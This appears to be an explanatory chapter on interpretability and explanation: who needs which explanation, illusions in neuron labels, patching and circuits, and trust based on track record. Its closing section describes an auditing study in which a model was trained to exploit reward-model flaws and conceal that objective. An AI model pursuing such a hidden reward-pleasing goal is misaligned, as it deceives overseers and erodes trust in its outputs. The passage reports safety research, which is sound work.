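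This account helps explain why some ways of simplifying a graph are better than others. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes between counting the entities in an explanation and measuring the length of its description. Putting 30 features under one label reduces the count from 30 to 1, but it shortens the description only if the features have something in common that lets a reader predict what they do. If the reader still has to remember 30 separate roles, the label only saves space in the diagram.

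Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the length of a description relative to the reader's background knowledge, so the same graph can be surveyable for a specialist but not for a newcomer. A specialist can describe a large part of the graph as an "induction head", while someone who doesn't know the term would first need several paragraphs of explanation.

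## A medical diagnosis prompt: who needs which explanation

The explanation a person needs depends on their role as well as their background knowledge. An engineer repairing a diagnostic system has to find the step that went wrong, while a patient may only want to know why the doctor asked an odd question. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik applies Humphreys's definition of opacity to each role separately, asking which elements of a system someone in that role needs to know. A bank teller who doesn't know that a loan system expects dates with the year first can't operate it properly, however much they know about neural networks.

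### Six roles and four questions

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles, and Zednik adopts the list. Creators build the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors use those outputs to make decisions. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, and data-subjects are the people whose personal data helped train the system. Examiners test, audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles.

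Zednik then uses Marr's levels to work out which questions people in each role need answered. His main example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to someone.

| Question | Marr's level | In the loan example | Who mainly asks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Computational theory | Which risk score it gives for a particular income, birth date and address | Operators |
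| Why does it do that? | Computational theory | Which facts about applicants the score tracks, such as whether a foreign place of birth raises it | Executors, examiners, data-subjects, decision-subjects |
| How does it do that? | Algorithm | Which categories of applicant it has learned, and how they affect the score | Creators |
| Where does it happen? | Implementation | Which hardware stores and processes the data | Creators, occasionally others |

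Answering a why-question, in the sense used here, means showing that the system's behaviour matches a regularity in its environment, such as a link between low income and missed repayments. Zednik therefore thinks that many people can make a system transparent to themselves by studying its environment, without looking inside the network.

Tomsett and colleagues also apply their roles to a system that advises doctors. Medical staff operate it, the patient is the decision-subject, and a body such as the UK's General Medical Council may examine it. The researchers disagreed among themselves about who the executor is, because the doctor is responsible for the treatment but the patient decides whether to have it. If patients count as executors too, they need enough information to weigh the advice before deciding, not just an account of it afterwards.

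### A diagnosis the prompt never named

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a medical question. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and tests showed slightly raised liver enzymes. The prompt asked which one other symptom to check for. Haiku's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a word that did not appear in the prompt. Preeclampsia is a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure.

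In the researchers' simplified attribution graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activate a group of features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributes most, then blood pressure, and the other findings much less. The preeclampsia features then activate features for further signs that would confirm the diagnosis, including the two that Haiku was most likely to name. Features for an alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, are also active.

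To test the graph, the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features in Haiku itself. Features for the signs of preeclampsia became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disorders. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped produce the original answer, but weaker evidence that the rival diagnosis produced the new answer, since many illnesses reduce appetite.

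In the rationale after its answer, Haiku wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, so a doctor could have learned the suspected diagnosis by reading it. The graph and the experiment add evidence that this diagnosis influenced the answer. This evidence is useful because a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. For example, Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 wrongly described carrying the 1.

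Some of the team's other medical graphs were less tidy. In one case, a woman developed a severe headache at the gym, and Haiku's answer was to ask about neck stiffness. Features for bleeding around the brain promoted this answer, but features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not very likely. In another, a man had become tired and breathless over a month, and his ankles swelled in the evenings. Haiku's answer was to ask about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the swelling and breathlessness, as they should. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, received only weak input from the listed symptoms. Asking about chest pain is a good way to distinguish these conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether Haiku had compared them.

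Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku uses many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. They chose textbook cases, and they warn that the results don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

### What each person gets from the graph

Suppose a hospital used a system like Haiku to suggest questions for patients, and researchers could produce a graph for each suggestion. Four of the people involved would need different things.

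| Person and role | What they need to know | What the preeclampsia graph gives them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (creator) | How intermediate steps lead to the answer, so that they can correct mistakes | An intermediate step confirmed by experiment, but no account of many other medical features that were active |
| Clinician (operator and executor) | What to enter, and whether the advice rests on good medical reasons | The suspected diagnosis and the findings that counted most, but not how often such advice is right |
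| Patient (decision-subject) | Why the doctor is asking this question, and what would have changed it | Very little, unless someone translates it |
| Regulator (examiner) | Whether the system is safe and fair for the patients doctors will use it on | One mechanism in one textbook case, which may suggest further tests |

Data-subjects would learn nothing from the graph about the use of their data.

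The clinician's row doesn't fit neatly into Zednik's scheme. He says executors ask why-questions, which are about the world, while how-questions are about the network's internal states. But the preeclampsia features are internal states that represent a disease. When the researchers name them, they describe a step in Haiku's computation and also tell the doctor which medical connection the advice relies on. A doctor who thinks the liver results deserve more weight can see that they counted for little here. So feature-based explanations can answer both kinds of question, provided the labels are right.

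Yishan Zhou and David Danks would probably give the graph to the developer alone. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), they divide people into engineers, users and "affectees", and match each group with a kind of intelligibility:

- Engineers need to know the causal process inside the system so that they can improve it or adapt it to new uses.
- Users need to know what the system can and can't do in the setting where they work.
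- Affectees need to know what makes a difference, meaning how a change in the inputs they control would change the output.

On this account, a doctor should learn how well the system performs with pregnant patients, which a graph of a single prompt can't show. A patient who wonders whether her pregnancy prompted the question could find out if someone removed the pregnancy from the description and ran the system again, and neither she nor the doctor would need to see any of the model's features.

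This seems right about the patient but too quick about the doctor. A good record with pregnant patients doesn't settle whether to follow the advice for this patient, who may be unusual in some way. The reasons behind the advice can help the doctor decide. Still, Zhou and Danks are right to value intelligibility only as a means to people's ends. A busy doctor might do better with an accurate system and no graph than with a graph that takes ten minutes to read. Zhou and Danks also acknowledge that simplifying explanations for the public may give people false expectations of what the system can do.

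### Do examiners need to look inside?

Zednik assigns why-questions to examiners because they have to find out, for example, whether a loan system discriminates against people born abroad. They can often do this without knowing how the system calculates its decisions. He is not entirely consistent, though, since his conclusion says that examiners also ask how-questions. Tomsett and colleagues had already said that examiners need information about a system's internal workings. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises schemes that divide people by role as too coarse. Auditors might want the detail about individual cases or features that such schemes associate with creators, even if the auditors know less about machine learning.

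One of Zednik's examples shows what an examiner could miss. Hupkes and colleagues studied small networks that read sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) one symbol at a time. A network could solve this sum in two ways.

| Strategy | Steps | Running total after reading the 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Work out each bracket when it closes | 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 |
| Go from left to right, changing signs where brackets require it | 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1 | 6 |

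Both strategies give −1, so we can't tell from the answer which one a network uses. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read the running total from the first network's activations, and the totals fitted the left-to-right strategy better. Greif uses the term "multiple realisability" for the possibility that different strategies give the same answer.

A regulator has reason to care which strategy a network uses mainly because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Two medical systems might both ask about visual disturbances in 500 written cases of preeclampsia, one by combining pregnancy with high blood pressure and the other by recognising the style of an examination question and recalling the usual answer. They could still behave differently in a clinic, where patients describe their pain in their own words.

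A regulator could discover this without looking inside the system, by rewording the cases. But they would have to think of rewording them, and there are many other things they might vary. If a graph showed that features for examination-style text contributed to the answer, they would know what to test next. Answers to how-questions are therefore useful to examiners mainly because they suggest where a system's behaviour might change. A graph without such features would be much less informative, since the method may have missed them.

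Tomsett and colleagues point out that for examiners to investigate past decisions, the system must either store its explanations or be able to reproduce them. To reproduce an attribution graph, the provider would have to keep the prompt, the exact version of the model and the transcoder used to analyse it. Otherwise, a hospital whose supplier replaced the model every few months might be unable to find out why an earlier version gave certain advice.

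Zednik gives a weaker reason for denying answers to how-questions to the people a decision affects. He imagines that the loan system has learned a category resembling "foolhardy" and puts a past victim of a Ponzi scheme in it, although a bank employee would see nothing unusual about the application. He presents the category as something creators need to know about, but the applicant would surely want to know about it too. Learning that the fraud counted against them would be a start, but they could argue their case better if they also knew that the system had used it to put them in that category. Zednik replies in effect that a person's data belong to them, while the data structures that process those data belong to the company. Even if this limits what people can demand, they still need the same information.

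### The right to an explanation in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. When Zednik wrote in 2019, legal scholars disagreed over whether this was a right to an explanation. He suggested reading "logic" as the regularities a system has learned between facts about the world, which would give people answers to why-questions but not how-questions.

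In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union resolved much of this disagreement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles by which the system had actually used their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. By the same reasoning, a company couldn't meet its duty by giving the customer an attribution graph. It might be sufficient to tell the customer how the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is very close to what Zhou and Danks recommend for affectees.

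The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it normally wouldn't cover a decision a doctor makes using her own judgement after reading a suggested question. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies to particular high-risk uses, including credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, but not to most diagnostic software, which the Act groups with medical devices. The pregnant patient therefore can't clearly rely on either right.

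Even a broad right would not make every explanation understandable to its recipient. Zednik accepts that some systems may be intelligible only to people who have mastered difficult techniques. He suggests that society could then protect people's rights in other ways, such as using expert witnesses in court. The patient would have to trust the expert, much as patients already trust radiologists to read scans.

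### True explanations that people should reject

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, argues that Zednik's framework leaves out the social and moral values by which people judge explanations. Kasirzadeh imagines Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Suppose the explanation is that Nora is a woman. That may be true, and she may understand it perfectly, but it isn't a good explanation, because the system should not have used her gender.

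In the preeclampsia graph, Haiku's answer depends heavily on the patient's pregnancy, which is sensible because preeclampsia is a condition of pregnancy. A hiring system that relied on pregnancy to predict a candidate's performance would be discriminatory. Researchers might draw very similar graphs for the two systems, with an edge from "pregnant" to a feature that determines the output. They would need moral or legal standards to say which edge is acceptable, and no experiment on the network could supply those standards.

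Sometimes the objectionable choice is in the design of the system rather than in the network. Kasirzadeh cites a study of systems used to direct scarce healthcare resources to the patients who would benefit most. The systems measured benefit by predicted healthcare costs, which led to unjust results for Black patients. A circuit study might explain exactly how such a system predicts costs without addressing whether cost is a fair measure of benefit. Kasirzadeh therefore wants explanations to cover design choices too, including the training data, the features that describe people and the goal that training optimises, none of which attribution graphs cover.

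The objection is a little unfair to Zednik, because the examiners in his framework look for discrimination and the framework would help them find it. Knowing that a system penalises women is a first step towards objecting. But he takes people's roles as given and asks what they need to know to perform them, without considering whether the roles are fair or who decides what the system should do.

Kasirzadeh also objects that the six roles exclude policy-makers, ethicists and social scientists. Some of these people could count as examiners. But a minister deciding whether hospitals should use diagnostic models at all is not auditing any particular system, and would learn more from evidence about many hospitals than from any number of graphs.

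### Can people outside the field use these explanations?

Doctors might at least be able to understand individual features. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts were tested on 30 features from a model that retrieves medical texts. For each feature, they read a description and a passage, then judged whether the feature would be active on that passage. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 features, and for the other three they wrongly expected the feature to be inactive. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the experts saw some of the easiest ones. The experts also judged one feature at a time, whereas a reader of the preeclampsia graph has to follow how features combine.

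In a trial with 61 non-experts, Lincroft and colleagues got inconclusive results about what people learned but found that they were willing to experiment. Of the 32 participants who used the patching tool, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used the older teaching tool. The patching tool's users also reported less mental effort, and most of the difficulties they described were with the interface rather than the ideas. The patching tool doesn't show circuits or attribution graphs, though, so the trial didn't test whether non-experts could use those.

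Running an experiment is also easier than knowing what to conclude from it. In the team's earlier workshop for philosophy students, several participants declined to say how good the technique was, or said they trusted it because of the people teaching them. Some, mostly those who had been the most confident beforehand, became less confident that they could explain how language models produce text. Lincroft and colleagues see this drop in confidence as a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations.

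They also noticed that beginners have trouble when a patch changes nothing. A researcher may infer that the information is elsewhere in the network, but to a beginner the result looks the same as a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool. A doctor would face this difficulty if inhibiting the preeclampsia features had left Haiku's answer unchanged. The graph might have been wrong, the intervention might have been too weak, or another part of the network might have compensated. Working out which requires training in interpretability, not medicine.

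## Convincing explanations that failed

When a patch changes a network's answer as specialists expected and the proposed mechanism makes sense, they feel that they understand the network. Philosophers call this feeling the sense of understanding, and they disagree about how far to trust it. Some very plausible explanations of neural networks have failed closer tests.

### Why the feeling misleads

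Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that people tend to accept an explanation because it feels right, and that this feeling is a poor guide to truth. Ptolemy, for example, was sure the Earth lay at the centre of the universe because he thought the changing length of the day would make no sense otherwise.

Trout attributes much of the feeling to two biases that psychologists have measured. One is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about the most common causes of death and the odds that their answers were right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 should have been right about 99 per cent of the time, but they were right only 73 per cent. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, at least one answer in ten was wrong. Physicists and economists show the same bias in their own fields.

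The other is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. They later asked the same people to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84 per cent remembered their estimates as closer to what they believed had happened than they really were. Explanations are vulnerable to this bias because people usually construct them after learning the result. Trout describes a trick that exposes it, in which a colleague is told that people are more likely to help a stranger when many others are present, and explains why this is obvious before learning that the finding is false.

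Trout thinks the feeling does the most damage when it leads people to stop looking for other explanations. But the experiments he relies on concern facts and forecasts, and he only asserts that there is no reason to expect people to do better with explanations. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this more directly.

### How well do people understand a zipper?

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

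Participants rated their understanding of the mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and have found it in experts as well as novices. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes a growing view that scientists may not be so different from laypeople. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that the illusion affects scientific work.

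*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may overestimate how well they understand a device because they confuse knowing how to operate it with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake after finding a direction that reliably changes a model's answers.

Writing out a mechanism step by step is a good remedy for the illusion Rozenblit and Keil measured because it reveals missing steps, but it doesn't reveal false ones. Someone can give a complete account of a circuit, with a role for every head, and still get the roles wrong.

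### Can the feeling be reliable?

Stephen Grimm replies to Trout in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009) that the feeling of understanding can be reliable if a person's background beliefs are accurate. This would make the feeling more reliable for modular addition than for most of what language models do, because researchers know the mathematics of addition so well. Knowing the mathematics well is not always enough, though, since two teams reached conflicting accounts of the networks that combine shuffles.

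Trout accepts that people judge their own accuracy well when they have a good theory of the process. But he asks what the feeling of understanding adds, since the theory alone seems to explain why they judge well. In his view, "there is no substitute for simply being (approximately) right".

Understanding may not depend on the feeling of understanding. De Regt's *Discussion note* (2004) answers Trout by defending a pragmatic kind of understanding that does matter for knowledge. If such understanding is a skill in using a theory, as de Regt's later work holds, the feeling could still be useful when it leads scientists to theories they can work with. Trout objected in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had misread his proposal. Their views are closer than this exchange suggests, since according to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Trout too identifies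 understanding with what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. On either view, a researcher who feels sure about a circuit still has to show that they can use it to predict something.

### A neuron that changed its meaning

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined single neurons in BERT, an early language model. A common way to label a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most strongly, and they did this separately for several text datasets. A neuron's top sentences could share an obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. The same was true of directions that combined several neurons.

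Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two scores, one for how much a sentence is about music and one for how much it is about dates.

| Dataset | Top sentence | Music | Dates | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from a website | "Which song has the best chorus?" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Encyclopaedia articles | "The treaty took effect on 4 May 1672." | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the website has few questions about dates, a researcher who looks only at that website will call this a music neuron, and more of its questions will seem to confirm the label. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to datasets like these, each of which covers only a narrow part of English, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. They recommend testing a label on several datasets.

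Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's accuracy, which is how well it fits the data researchers had when they proposed it, from its fruitfulness, which is how well it fits data they had not yet seen. The music label is accurate but not fruitful. One could revise it to say that the neuron detects music on the website and dates in the encyclopaedia, but a third dataset might then require another exception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning hard to adjust to fit contrary results.

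### A patch that worked for the wrong reason

Labels from top sentences are only correlational, but patching, which intervenes on the model, can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examined subspace patching, which replaces an activation along only one or a few directions and leaves the rest unchanged. It showed that such a patch can change a model's answer in just the expected way by activating a pathway the model wasn't using.

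A tiny network illustrates the problem. Its output should equal its input, and it has three hidden units. The first copies the input, but nothing later uses it. The second is always 0, although the output would include twice its value. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. The rule is therefore:

output = 2 × second unit + third unit

A researcher now patches the direction made up of equal parts of the first two units. These units sum to 1 when the input is 1, and to 5 when the input is 5. The patch adds 2 to each unit to raise the sum from 1 to 5.

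| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from the run on 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output becomes 5, as if the direction carried the input. The same patch works for every pair of inputs, so repeating it on new numbers won't expose the mistake. In an ordinary run, however, neither unit affects the output. If the researcher replaced both units completely with their values from the other run, 5 and 0, the output would stay at 1. An effect from patching a small part of the activation is suspicious when patching all of it changes nothing.

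Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John" and in factual recall. They don't reject subspace patching, and they give an example from the "Mary" task where it succeeded, in which earlier circuit analysis had suggested where to look.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would include some intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also pointed out that explanations from their own search method still let people predict and manipulate a model. This is a fair defence if the goal is to control the output, but it doesn't explain how the network normally gets its answer, which in the tiny network is through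 the third unit.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. When they labelled and scored the features automatically, those from the random transformers scored about as interpretable as those from trained ones.

A transformer with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so an autoencoder could find a feature that is active on "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. The label "Tuesday" would be correct, even on new texts, but it would not show that training had produced the feature or that the network used it for anything.

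*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found "active" brain regions. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 200 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about ten will seem significant by chance. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for a random version of BERT, in which some activations correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

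Correcting for the number of tests removes that false result, but some are harder to remove. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. On 1,000 sentences, probes for positive and negative reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT. The researchers then made 100 random copies of BERT, trained probes on those and calculated:

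*p* = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If 7 of the 100 copies did at least as well as the trained network, *p* would be 8/101, or 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. By this test, no layer of the trained BERT was distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers did comparatively better. In a second experiment, which probed for parts of speech, the trained network beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

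These experiments show that a probe's success is poor evidence that training taught the network to compute the property the probe detects. A probe can probably learn from the words themselves that "awful" is negative, and random copies of BERT preserve enough about the words for this to work. BERT may still contain information about sentiment or grammar.

The right control depends on the claim. Randomising one block of layers tests whether that block matters, while shuffling the labels tests whether the method finds patterns in noise. A partly trained network can show when a structure appeared. Several of these controls need little compute, even for large models. Twenty random versions are enough to reach a *p* below 0.05.

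### Every explanation of a tiny network

An explanation can beat a random control without being the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched in two ways. In the first, they started with circuits, running every possible subnetwork by itself and keeping those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. In the second, they started with an algorithm, a logical formula for XOR. They matched its intermediate steps to groups of units and swapped the values of those units between runs. A match passed if every swap changed the output as the formula predicted.

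The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. The second search tried only two formulas and found 159 matches that passed, including some for each formula.

A single unit in another of their XOR networks shows how such readings can conflict. Méloux and colleagues report the cut-offs below, but the activations are invented.

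| Inputs | Activation | Is it above −0.003? | Is it above 0.321? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| One 0, one 1 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Both 1 | −0.1 | No | No |
| Reading of the unit | | "not both" | "neither" |

This unit signals that the inputs are not both 1 if we use the lower cut-off, and that neither input is 1 if we use the higher one. A second unit in the same circuit can take the other role. Half of the circuit's 24 valid readings assign the roles one way, and half assign them the other way.

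Part of this conflict comes from requiring the unit to be read as a logic gate. The unit seems to distinguish three cases, so the description "its activation falls as more inputs are 1" might replace both readings. The first search also never tests the readings by intervention. Across networks of this size, an average of 107,000 explanations passed the first search, while about 10 passed the second.

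Those ten or so can also be more alike than they seem. In the network with the unit above, 4 of 56 formulas passed. One is "at least one, and not both", another is "not (both or neither)", and the other two add redundant steps. People who understood any of the four would have the same basic idea of how the network computes XOR, but they would still disagree about where it happens, because either of two units could carry the signal for "at least one". Méloux and colleagues' totals don't separate real disagreements from rewordings like these, so they probably overstate how many different beliefs a person could form about the algorithm.

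When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match in the second search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate also had multiple explanations.

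Nobody can search a language model this way, but Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might be smaller in language models, but say someone would have to show this.

### Does it matter if explanations conflict?

A pragmatist can say that if a circuit lets an engineer predict and control the behaviour they care about, they may often have no reason to ask whether another circuit would do so equally well. But this depends on the engineer knowing which uses of the circuit are safe. Two circuits that agree on every tested prompt might lead the engineer to remove different attention heads.

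Pluralists, such as Potochnik, say that science needs several explanations of one phenomenon because people have different aims and simplify in different ways. For example, an account of a network's training and an account of its circuits can both be true. Méloux and colleagues anticipated this reply by fixing the aim and the method of simplifying, so their explanations are rival answers to the same question. They also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because no experiment can separate those two versions, whereas an intervention nobody has tried might separate rival claims about which of two units carries a signal.

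*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of conflict between explanations. Sometimes the data are too limited to choose between them, and it helps to restrict what counts as an explanation, for example by requiring simplicity. In other cases the network has several mechanisms, each sufficient alone, and researchers need more varied interventions to tell them apart. Simplicity alone often isn't enough to choose an explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation, and many of their conflicting circuits are equally small.

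If several explanations survive testing, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them rather than picking one. Readers could then see what the explanations have in common. For the XOR network, they would learn that it combines "not both" with "not neither", and that the tests so far don't determine where it does so. Someone who had read about only one circuit would probably be more confident despite knowing less. Those who think there is one true algorithm also have reason to report every surviving explanation, because they can't claim to have found the algorithm until they have ruled out the alternatives.

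### Tests for a good story

Each of these mistakes can pass a test that would expose another.

| Mistaken conclusion | A test it passes | A test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The BERT neuron detects music | More sentences from the same dataset | Sentences from a different dataset |
| The patched direction carries the input | The same patch on new inputs | Replacing both units completely |
| Training produced the "Tuesday" feature | New texts containing the word | The same method on a random network |
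| This is the circuit for XOR | All possible inputs | A search for other circuits |

Predictions on new inputs are therefore necessary but not sufficient, and they have to be risky. A prediction is risky if a rival hypothesis implies a different result. Researchers should also write the prediction down before running the experiment, because almost any result can seem expected in hindsight.

Blind evaluation could test whether specialists' sense of understanding is reliable. Researchers could mix features from trained and random networks, hide where each came from and ask specialists which ones the trained network had learned. For circuits, they could adapt Trout's trick by showing specialists some real attribution graphs and others with the labels swapped. If the specialists found both kinds equally convincing, their confidence in the real graphs would be very little evidence that those graphs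 were correct. If they could pick out the false ones, their sense of understanding would be reliable for that kind of graph, roughly as Grimm suggests.

Researchers don't need all these controls while they are still exploring. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that only generates hypotheses, and reading the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is still a quick way to generate one. The controls become necessary once someone claims that the hypothesis correctly describes how the network works.

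## Auditing language models: trust from track record or from mechanism

People have relied on paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) use the drug to argue that trust doesn't require understanding. Patients trust a medicine because it did well in clinical trials and they consider the agency that approved it credible. People deciding whether a language model is safe to release could reason the same way, and would then have much less need for circuit explanations.

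### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a theory of this kind of trust for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They called it computational reliabilism, after reliabilism, an older view in epistemology that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán extends the theory to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency* (2026). By his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time.

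Durán treats reliability as more than a good record. It is a propensity to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet. This propensity can't be observed directly, so people infer it from what he calls reliability indicators. His work with Formanek emphasised four. First, programmers verify that the code does the calculation it should, and validate the results against measurements. Second, they check that a result is robust, meaning that it survives changes in the model's assumptions. Third, they look at past successes and failures, such as the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses. Fourth, experts judge whether the system suits its purpose.

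In the newer version, Durán adds the debates in which a scientific community accepts or rejects a system's results. A search system called BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and scientists warned that the drug could expose patients with weak immune systems to other viruses. Durán thinks this debate helped establish when people should accept the system's results.

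None of these indicators requires tracing how the system reached a particular output, and Durán thinks that tracing it would not justify the output. His example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had apparently found a real pattern in the photographs. But its output would not justify calling anyone a criminal, because the system has no connection with what researchers know about crime, and knowing which facial measurements it used would not supply that connection.

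This seems right, but knowing the measurements could give people a reason to distrust the system. If the network relied on whether people were smiling, its accuracy would be of little interest. Durán acknowledges that a defender of explanation methods could make a similar reply.

### What a good record leaves open

Durán also describes a network that predicted the risk to pneumonia patients and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The ratings were statistically accurate, but physicians wrongly assumed that the network was comparing patients who received the same care. If a hospital used the ratings to decide whom to send home, it would change the care that had made the ratings accurate. A doctor could foresee this problem if they knew that asthma lowered the rating, but not if they knew only the network's record.

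Rare errors are another difficulty. Durán credits Humphreys with the point that a system can be right almost always and still make a few very serious mistakes. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. If the model then handles ten million conversations a day, it will do the dangerous thing in about 100 of them.

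Epistemologists also object that reliabilism does not specify which process must be reliable. One could describe the source of an answer as a model, its latest version, or that version working unsupervised on a company's code for several hours. The track record may be excellent under one description and almost nonexistent under another. Durán accepts that some systems are reliable only locally and gives no general rule for weighing conflicting indicators.

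His definition is also about whether outputs are true, whereas an auditor may want to know whether a model has a harmful objective that it has not yet acted on. A model with such an objective could give correct answers for months, and its record would look the same as a harmless model's.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that this second stage had not rewarded, which is good evidence that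 it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models rather than a list of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective. The successful teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data.

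Examining a model's features and searching its training data could support each other. On its own, a soup recipe with chocolate in it just looks odd. But if a feature active on the recipe is also active on documents about reward models, an auditor has a possible cause and knows what to search for in the training data. An auditor who starts with the data may find the documents sooner, but still has to show that they affected the model.

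We can't tell from the experiment how much the internal evidence added, because every team that could look inside the model could also search its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) comes closer to separating the two sources of evidence. It introduces a tool that turns activations into text. In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, automated auditors that used the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data.

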